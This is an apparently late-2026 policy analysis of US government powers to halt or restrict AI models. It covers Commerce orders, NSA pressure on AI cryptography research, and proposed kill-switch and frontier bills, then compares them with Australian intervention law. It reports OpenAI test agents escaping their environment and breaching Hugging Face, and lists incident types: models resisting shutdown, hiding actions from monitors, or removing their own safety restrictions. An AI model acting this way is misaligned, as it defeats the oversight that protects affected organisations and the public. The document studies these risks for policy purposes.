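On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not put it on general sale. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were. About 20 organisations received access, all with government approval, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

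No law required OpenAI to agree, but the request was harder to refuse because its rival had just lost two models in one evening.

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together give the president control over which models reach the public. The think tank usually opposes Trump, and Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October piece on the unpublished framework. But the libertarian Cato Institute also criticized the steps, warning that developers would have to keep watching for the next "creative" use of an old law. Transformer argued that the government probably needs power over dangerous models but had built the worst version of a licensing system, with no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

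The critics are wrong about the law, because a developer that ignores the voluntary framework breaks no law by releasing a model. But they described June 2026 fairly well, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could sell its newest model widely until officials agreed. Lutnick himself said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It is harder to tell whether later releases have needed the same agreement, because the framework is secret.

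The secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over limits on military use of its models, and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, saying it proved the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

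None of this shows that officials acted out of spite. Amazon's report was a real trigger, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. But a company that suspects unfair treatment has no published standard to compare its case with, which also makes it hard for an honest official to disprove the suspicion.

Anthropic accepts government power over model releases in principle. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Several bills in Congress would create a similar power.

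### Cryptography, where the government asked for silence

By December the government was also trying to restrict a subject of research. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely slow to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. RSA, a widely used method, depends on this. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many web connections and digital currencies, depends on a different calculation that is also hard to reverse.

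Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could reverse both. Specialists have therefore been designing replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, that rely on other hard problems. AI could make the change more urgent by finding shortcuts that work on existing computers. Such a shortcut would be worse than an ordinary vulnerability because fixing one program would not remove it, and everyone who used the method would have to change to another.

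Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July, reported that Mythos Preview had helped find two such shortcuts. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. Neither affected systems in use. Other researchers could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours, but checking claims like the one about AES takes expert effort, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026).

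The findings that worried the NSA came later and remain unpublished. On 2 December, the agency urged organisations to speed up the switch to post-quantum cryptography. The New York Times reported the next day that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that the companies were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause, but Reuters reported the next day that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that Anthropic had been holding back since October, according to The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026).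 Both accounts could be true if most of the work stopped and small teams continued.

Outsiders cannot check the findings, but a British official has also backed them. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger.

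### Why nobody can change encryption alone

Suppose Nevada decides to move all its systems to post-quantum methods. A resident's phone and the state's website can use a new method only if both support it. Apple or Google writes the phone's software, and the state buys its server software from another company. If some residents have old phones that don't support the new method, the state must either keep accepting the old one or lock those residents out.

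Digital signatures, which computers use to check that an update really comes from the software's maker, make the problem harder. If attackers can forge the old kind of signature, the maker has to switch to the new kind and every customer's computer has to stop accepting the old one. A computer that still accepts the old kind will install a forged update.

A national government can order its own banks to change methods, but those banks exchange payments with banks abroad, so a country that invented its own method would cut itself off from everyone else's systems. Changing methods also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied, since the spy can store them and read them once a shortcut exists.

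A few large companies can still carry out much of the switch to post-quantum encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and the main browser makers have since added post-quantum protection to many web connections without users having to do anything. But a browser maker cannot update a water utility's pump controller, which will probably be among the last things to change.

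The people who must make the change also need to know how urgent it is. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the digital currency network Ethereum, said on 6 December that the cryptography its operators rely on was "no longer comfortably safe". He complained of having to make decisions based on "whisper networks" because the companies had not said what they had found.

### Whether to slow the research

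Attackers could immediately use a published shortcut for breaking encryption, while replacing the encryption takes years. This is a strong argument against publishing details but a weaker one against looking for shortcuts, since a company can report a discovery to the government and tell the public only which methods to abandon.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, argues against slowing research. She wants careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their joint statement and said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

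HAWK gives this argument some support. Specialists were still considering it as a future standard when Anthropic found the weakness, so they learned of the problem before the world depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is now choosing new cryptographic methods.

But HAWK was not yet in use, and the weaknesses found in the autumn concern cryptography that people rely on now. A pause in that case might provide more time, though probably only months if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about as much in cryptography as in hacking. The NSA could use the delay to protect the most sensitive systems, but most of the world would still be using the old methods when it ended.

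The NSA is considering further rules, according to Reuters. It might require security clearances for people doing sensitive work, demand a first look at important findings, and limit the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses. A first look would help the NSA warn organisations, but it would also help the agency read foreign messages, which gives it a reason to keep a weakness secret. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become formal or which agency would enforce them.

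### Orders, requests and a voluntary accord

On 29 September the government tried a gentler approach when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking other systems. Each company will have an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor to test them, and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed.

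The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method. In December the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month, but they have until January to set standards for their controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

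| | Order to Anthropic | Requests to developers | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Models withdrawn within hours | GPT-5.6 limited from its first day; cryptography work slowed over weeks | Three months to hire auditors |
| Clarity | Named two models, but set no conditions for their return | No published terms | Two published pages without a testing method |
| Legal check | A lawsuit, after the order takes effect | Almost nothing for a court to review | None, because nobody can enforce it |
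| Room for favouritism | Officials chose the company and the exemptions | Officials approved who got GPT-5.6 | Same terms for all six, but no common auditor |

The order looks the most heavy-handed, but it is the only one of these that a company or customer could realistically challenge in court. Requests are easier to abuse. The public often learns of them from the press, and a company that agrees to one usually gives up its best chance to contest it. Companies also comply partly because an order might follow. The accord treats its signatories most equally, but it is much too slow for an emergency.

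The Commerce Department could make its orders clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department publish an export control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know in advance which abilities concern the government. That would leave less room for favouritism, though it would not settle whether remote use of a model is an export.

Even a clear export control would have done little against the Hugging Face breach. It could have kept foreigners from using OpenAI's models, but the attack came from an internal test with no outside customers. The accord covers unintended hacking of this kind but gives no official the power to stop it.

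## Bills that would let the US government halt an AI model

Five proposals would give the US government clear power to halt an AI model in some circumstances. Three come from members of the House of Representatives, one from a senator, and one from Anthropic, whose models the government restricted in June. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Form | Main power | Effect on state AI law |
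|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, 23 July | Order a company to restrict or shut down a model after an incident | Almost none |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, 23 July; revision outlined 19 November | Suspend a model's development, release or internal use | July text overrides state rules in three areas; revision keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act | House outline, 19 November | Stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Keeps stronger state laws |
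| MONITOR Act | Senate proposal | Withhold approval for a release | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft, reported 16 October | Ask a judge to halt a model | Overrides state rules in three areas |

### The AI Kill Switch Act, step by step

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Under the bill, officials could give an order only after an incident had occurred. This is narrower than the description in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), which said the bill would let the government shut down or slow models it deems too dangerous.

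The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It covers companies that offer such systems to outside users and earned at least $500 million from the systems in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and to cut off either all users or only a suspicious account. CISA would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital that relied on the model would cope much better with an earlier version than with a sudden shutdown.

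Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

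Only the third requires any harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and deciding that an incident had occurred.

The company would have to preserve the model's files and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would check compliance through an audit, the system's own records or an on-site inspection, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

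A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine is almost 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. The biggest developers could afford it for a while, but the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

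### Whether it would have reached the Hugging Face breach

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, which they cited. They also pointed to the June order against Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. But the published text is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone it had been attacked, so the drafters probably did not have the breach in mind. That may explain why the bill fits the breach badly.

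OpenAI easily qualifies as a covered company, but the bill may not cover its models. The bill defines a covered company as one that operates a covered technology, offers "such technology" to outsiders and earned $500 million from it the year before. If "such technology" means large AI systems in general, the bill covers everything OpenAI runs. If it means the particular model, the bill would exclude the research model that ran most of the attacking agents, because OpenAI never sold it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the rest, because it earned nothing in 2025. The broad reading is more sensible, since the narrow one would exempt every new model for its first year, but a company facing a shutdown would argue for the narrow one.

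The exemption for testing is a bigger obstacle. An incident does not count if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to take place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's environment no longer met that condition once the agents escaped. But the bill sets no such condition for other structured testing, and a hacking test with 898 set tasks was certainly structured.

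CISA could reply that the test covered only OpenAI's systems, since no task involved attacking Hugging Face. That is probably the better argument, but Congress could settle the matter with one sentence ending the exemption once a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

An order would still have come too late. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended. The duty to maintain a shutdown system might have helped more, since staff took hours to begin stopping the tests after the alarm on 19 July.

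### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, so it would cover OpenAI's research model if that model's training exceeded the threshold. It has no general exemption for tests.

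The Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk would have to come from one of three sources: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading human control.

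Hundreds of agents were attacking outside companies in July, but the losses were far below $1 billion. The bill's standard is risk, though, so officials could have acted before losses reached that amount. A Secretary could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face could also have broken into something far more important. OpenAI would have answered that the agents were only looking for information about their test, and a reasonable official could have accepted either argument.

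The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger, without warning the company if there was no time. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the matter. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at the latest. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

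No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so similar restrictions under this bill could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. The bill would still improve on the June restrictions by requiring the Secretary to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and to send Congress a copy within three days.

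The bill would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would only partly block the route the government used in June, because officials could give a different reason, such as the danger that a foreign military would use the model. The company would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

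Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face 10 years in prison. Orders would also cover models derived from the original, including modified versions and new models trained largely on its answers, so a company could not avoid an order by releasing the same model under another name.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, which would provide much of the government's information. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer criticizes the revised bill for setting no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the lack of detailed standards in the July version a strength, because verifiers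 can update their methods faster than Congress can update a law. That defence is reasonable as long as there are enough good verifiers, and the bill would require Congress's auditors to check every year whether there are.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would include civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Transformer reports that it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities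 grow.

Those provisions suit the Hugging Face breach better than an emergency order does. An evaluator at OpenAI might have questioned the June decision to let a suspicious test continue, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim for its losses. However, most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The MONITOR Act, proposed by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model, Transformer reports. Schiff doubts that companies can restrain themselves, because one that slows down for safety risks falling behind its rivals (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). The eleven organisations sharing a supplier faced the same problem, since protection paid for itself only if enough of the others also bought it. A common rule solves this problem, but requiring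 approval before release would not have covered a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, proposes rules for companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ calculations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in an independent evaluator.

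Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to stop a model, and offered several options. An agency might fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One suggested safeguard would make the agency go to court first. Another would let it act in an emergency, but the restriction would end after a set time unless a court upheld it.

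By October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a more specific draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent danger of damage above $1 billion, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even after finding such a risk, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could act.

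| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from such systems | Over 10²⁶ calculations in training | Over 10²⁵ calculations, from the largest companies (June framework) |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | The same figures, from three kinds of danger |
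| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Judge's role | Reviews the order afterwards | Reviews final orders only | Must agree first |
| Speed | Once the Secretary finds an incident | On delivery, without warning if necessary | Once the judge rules |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day; prison for wilful violations | Fines that rise with global revenue (June framework) |

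Getting a judge's agreement need not take long. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders the same day they receive a request, without hearing from the other side, and the FBI agent in the PlugX operation swore one warrant application by telephone. It is less clear what evidence the government could give the judge in the first few hours.

### Pricing an attack that is still spreading

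The cost of a large cyberattack becomes clear slowly. In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk took seven weeks to estimate its loss at up to $300 million. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Suppose that AI agents have broken into 2,000 organisations by Saturday morning, and the number is doubling every four hours. Officials do not know what each break-in costs.

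| Average loss per organisation | Damage so far | Time until $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $40 million | About 19 hours |
| $200,000 | $400 million | About 5 hours |
| $1 million | $2 billion | Already past |

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use a test of whether the damage is foreseeable, so officials would not have to wait for proof of $1 billion in damage, which would make the rule useless here. In all three rows, damage would pass $1 billion by Sunday morning if nothing slowed the attack. A judge willing to rely on that forecast could act on Saturday, but one who wanted evidence of the average loss could not. In a real attack, the growth rate, which is invented here, would be just as uncertain as the average loss.

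The definition of damage may cause more problems than the amount. The FRONTIER Act counts only damage to or loss of property, and Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft mirrors language in Californian law, which has the same limit. When Nevada's offices closed for days, much of the harm fell on people who could not get licences or appointments, and a court might not treat that as loss of property. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by counting economic damage in general.

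The FRONTIER Act also requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a hundred gangs used the same model to attack a few hundred businesses each, the total damage could pass $1 billion even if no single attack came close to that amount. ARTEX spread similarly, through many unconnected operators.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no incident disclosed by a leading AI developer has caused damage on this scale. That does not prove the threshold is too high, because a much lower one would give officials too much discretion. A $10 million threshold, for example, would let them halt almost any capable model they chose, since almost any could help criminals steal that much.

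The best approach may be to set lower thresholds for milder measures. Officials could be allowed to make a company suspend particular accounts or slow a model for a few days on evidence of a much smaller danger, and need the $1 billion forecast only for a full shutdown. The Kill Switch Act already lists the milder measures, but it would let officials order them only after an incident had happened.

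### False security and misuse

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, objects that a kill switch would give people a false sense of security and that officials could misuse it.

The first objection is largely right about open-weight models, because no order can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A government that relied mainly on a kill switch would be poorly prepared for attackers using those copies. But the Hugging Face agents ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, where a switch would have worked. A power that stops some attacks is still useful if the government also pays for monitoring and patching.

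The risk of misuse depends heavily on the wording. Under the Kill Switch Act, a model that hid a single action from a monitoring system could justify an order, even if the action was trivial. By August METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving, so an official looking for an excuse to punish a particular company might well find one. The order has to be proportionate, but the company would be contesting that while its model was switched off. Requiring that the hidden action create a serious risk would remove much of the potential for misuse.

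The FRONTIER Act's high threshold and its requirement that the Secretary publish final orders protect companies better. Its main weakness is the delay before court review. Congress could let a judge examine a provisional order within a few days while the order stays in force, so the government could still act quickly.

### Models used only inside a company

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the group that helped METR investigate the breach, criticises rules that neglect models used only inside a company. Developers normally use their most capable models internally before selling them, and may never release some. A government that can act only once a model is released would therefore be unable to intervene when the company knows least about what the model can do.

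The July breach is strong evidence for Greenblatt's point. The FRONTIER Act addresses it most directly, because it would let the Secretary restrict internal use and require large developers to report catastrophic risks from that use. Under Anthropic's framework, companies would include substantially riskier internal models in their six-monthly risk reports, but would have to report separately on a new model only when they make it generally available. A risky internal model could therefore go unreported for months, while agents can break into another company in a few days.

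The case against covering internal use is that officials would supervise private research, much of it harmless, and would hold details that rivals and foreign spies want. An incident reporting rule would cost much less than routine inspection and would at least cover events like the June alarm. It would work only if it described what to report clearly enough that tired staff at night did not have to judge whether an alarm was serious.

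### A company that proposes its own rule

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. This overstates the threshold's effect, since it limits only the power to block a model. The draft bill would still require testing, independent evaluation and incident reports, and general laws on negligence and crime would still apply. The article also notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

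Anthropic's proposed rules use the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, and both follow California's law. The rules would apply to large developers, including Anthropic, and exempt smaller competitors, so they are not an obvious attempt to keep rivals out.

The company's interest shows more clearly in the draft's requirement that a judge decide. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have withdrawn Anthropic's models by letter in June, at least on the ground that they were dangerous. People with no stake in Anthropic also criticised that order, and requiring a judge's approval would protect every other developer too. But no regulator can act quickly if it has to win a court case first. The June framework's option of a temporary order that a court must later uphold would address both concerns, but the October draft reportedly omits it.

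Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. That seems fair. The draft covers fewer kinds of danger, leaving out chemical and nuclear weapons, and gives the government less authority to act alone.

### What happens to state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three states' laws as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and set rules for their own use of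 AI.

The July text would also leave a gap, because it would preempt state laws without delay but give developers up to a year to publish the safety plans it requires. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready, which would be easy to write into the bill.

The industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of following many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption the group assumes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers state AI laws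 in general, while the FRONTIER Act would displace only a few rules for a few very large developers, which can afford to file three similar reports.

Trahan's November revision would replace the ban with a federal minimum standard that keeps stronger state laws and overrides weaker ones. The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who decides whether a state law is stronger. A state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would resolve most such cases.

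Anthropic wrote in June that Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Its October draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the July FRONTIER Act. This is consistent with Anthropic's June position only if the draft meets that standard, which is doubtful because the draft limits the government's power to act.

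States would keep little power to halt a dangerous model under any of these proposals, but reporting rules give them some of the information they now lack. A federal rule that set only a minimum standard would, for example, preserve New York's duty to report attacks on critical infrastructure if that duty were stricter.

### What the new Congress changes

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act had gained more sponsors from both parties by October but had not received a recorded vote.

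*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the revision. The Democratic majority would probably be enough to pass the bill in the House, but going ahead without him could lose votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate and Democrats would need at least four Republicans.

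President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat in voting for the bill. But two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader until January, have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

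Disputes among Democrats could also slow legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. A bill that gives emergency powers to Homeland Security could go to a different committee from one that gives them to the Commerce Department, so the choice between the two may depend partly on which chair acts first.

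## Australia's and Japan's intervention laws

Australia has passed a law that lets officials work on a victim's network, and Japan has passed one that lets them disable an attacker's servers. None of the American proposals would allow either. During a cyberattack, Australia's government can order the owner of a power station or hospital to act and, if that fails, send in its own specialists. Japan's law gives its power to the police and military and covers servers abroad.

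### When Australia can intervene

Australia's power to intervene is in Part 3A of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. Parliament added Part 3A in December 2021 and widened the act from four kinds of asset to 22, according to ANAO, the national audit office. The act covers eleven sectors, including energy, water, health care, banking and data storage.

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018) requires the Minister for Home Affairs to be satisfied of four things before authorising intervention. An incident must have happened, be happening or be imminent. It must affect a critical infrastructure asset, or be likely to. There must be a material risk that it will seriously harm Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. There must also be no existing federal, state or territory regulation that can offer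 a practical and effective response. The Minister does not have to show the risk of serious harm if the incident relates to a declared national emergency.

Australian officials can act before a break-in because the law covers "imminent" incidents, whereas the FBI's clean-up warrants do not allow this. If a minister knew which water utilities hackers were about to attack, and some refused to disconnect their controllers, the minister could order them to. The requirement about existing regulation could rule out intervention at a bank, because its regulator may already be able to give the necessary orders.

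### From questions to orders to stepping in

If an incident meets the test, the Minister can authorise the Secretary of Home Affairs, the department's most senior civil servant, to use three powers of increasing severity.

An information-gathering direction requires a company to hand over information that may help officials decide whether to use their other powers. The company cannot refuse on the ground that the information might incriminate it, but prosecutors generally cannot use that information against it.

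An action direction orders a company to do something or to stop doing it. The Minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and that the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. A company is not liable for damages for what it does in good faith to comply, so a hosting company that cut off its customers on government orders would not have to compensate them.

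The step-in power is called an intervention request. It lets the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic spying and cyber defence agency, work on the company's computers. ASD staff can copy, change or delete data and programs, install software to analyse the system, and disconnect or remove machines. If the owner will not let them into a building, they can enter anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property but not against people. The staff must return any equipment they no longer need. They cannot attack whoever is responsible for the incident.

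| | Information-gathering direction | Action direction | Intervention request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | Cyber only |
| Who must agree | Home Affairs Minister | Home Affairs Minister | Home Affairs Minister, Prime Minister and Defence Minister |
| What the Minister must find about the company | Nothing; the power must be likely to help the response | Unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps | The same, and that an action direction would not work |
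| Maximum penalty for refusing | 150 penalty units | Two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both | 150 penalty units for withholding access or help |

A penalty unit was worth A$330 in 2025, and courts can fine companies up to five times the standard maximum. The largest fine in the table was therefore about A$250,000, which a big company could easily afford. The threat of prison for ignoring an action direction is probably a stronger deterrent.

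An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. The Minister can issue another as soon as it expires, but must consider how many have already been issued. Before authorising an action direction or an intervention, the Minister must show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. In an emergency, everyone involved can apply, agree and authorise by telephone, so four people could approve an intervention in an evening, but they must put it in writing within 48 hours.

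The slowest step may be the government finding out about the attack. A company has 12 hours after becoming aware of an incident that seriously disrupts an essential service to report it. If attackers moved as fast as some of those using ARTEX, ASD would often arrive after the break-in was complete, though it could still help stop the damage from spreading and get the attackers out.

No judge has to approve decisions under Part 3A. Parliament also exempted them from the law that companies normally use to challenge official decisions, though the constitution still lets companies ask the High Court to stop an unlawful one. The main checks are reports to a parliamentary committee and oversight of ASD by the independent Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security.

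### The 2024 amendments

Part 3A originally covered only cyber incidents, according to the headings in an earlier version on the Federal Register of Legislation. In November 2024 Parliament extended the powers to demand information and give orders to serious incidents of any kind, such as floods or physical sabotage. The step-in power still applies only to cyber incidents. A Home Affairs official called the new version a "last resort all hazards consequence management power", according to iTnews' *Dept Home Affairs continues building out the SOCI Act*.

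The Minister can now also order one company to give personal information to another, if the minister responsible for privacy law agrees. After the telephone company Optus lost data on nearly ten million people in 2022, the government had to change regulations before Optus could give banks the details they needed to watch for fraud. The Minister could now order that kind of sharing in a day.

A third change covers the computers where infrastructure companies keep important business data. If a company pays a supplier to store the data, the supplier becomes responsible for the system, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024). This reduces the risk that officials have power over a hospital but not over the firm that holds its records.

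### Whether anyone has used it

The government used none of the three powers in the year to June 2025, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *2024–25 Annual Report*. Companies reported two incidents serious enough for the 12-hour reporting deadline that year, and 127 less serious ones. There appears to be no public record of the powers being used in any other year.

This makes the law hard to judge. CISC's *Government Assistance*, the government's guidance for companies, describes intervention as an "absolute last resort", and the law firm Lander & Rogers expected it to be rare because a lawful authorisation requires complicated legal and technical judgements during a crisis. Companies may also cooperate because they know officials could force them to, but nobody outside the government can tell how often that happens.

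### What technology companies said in 2021

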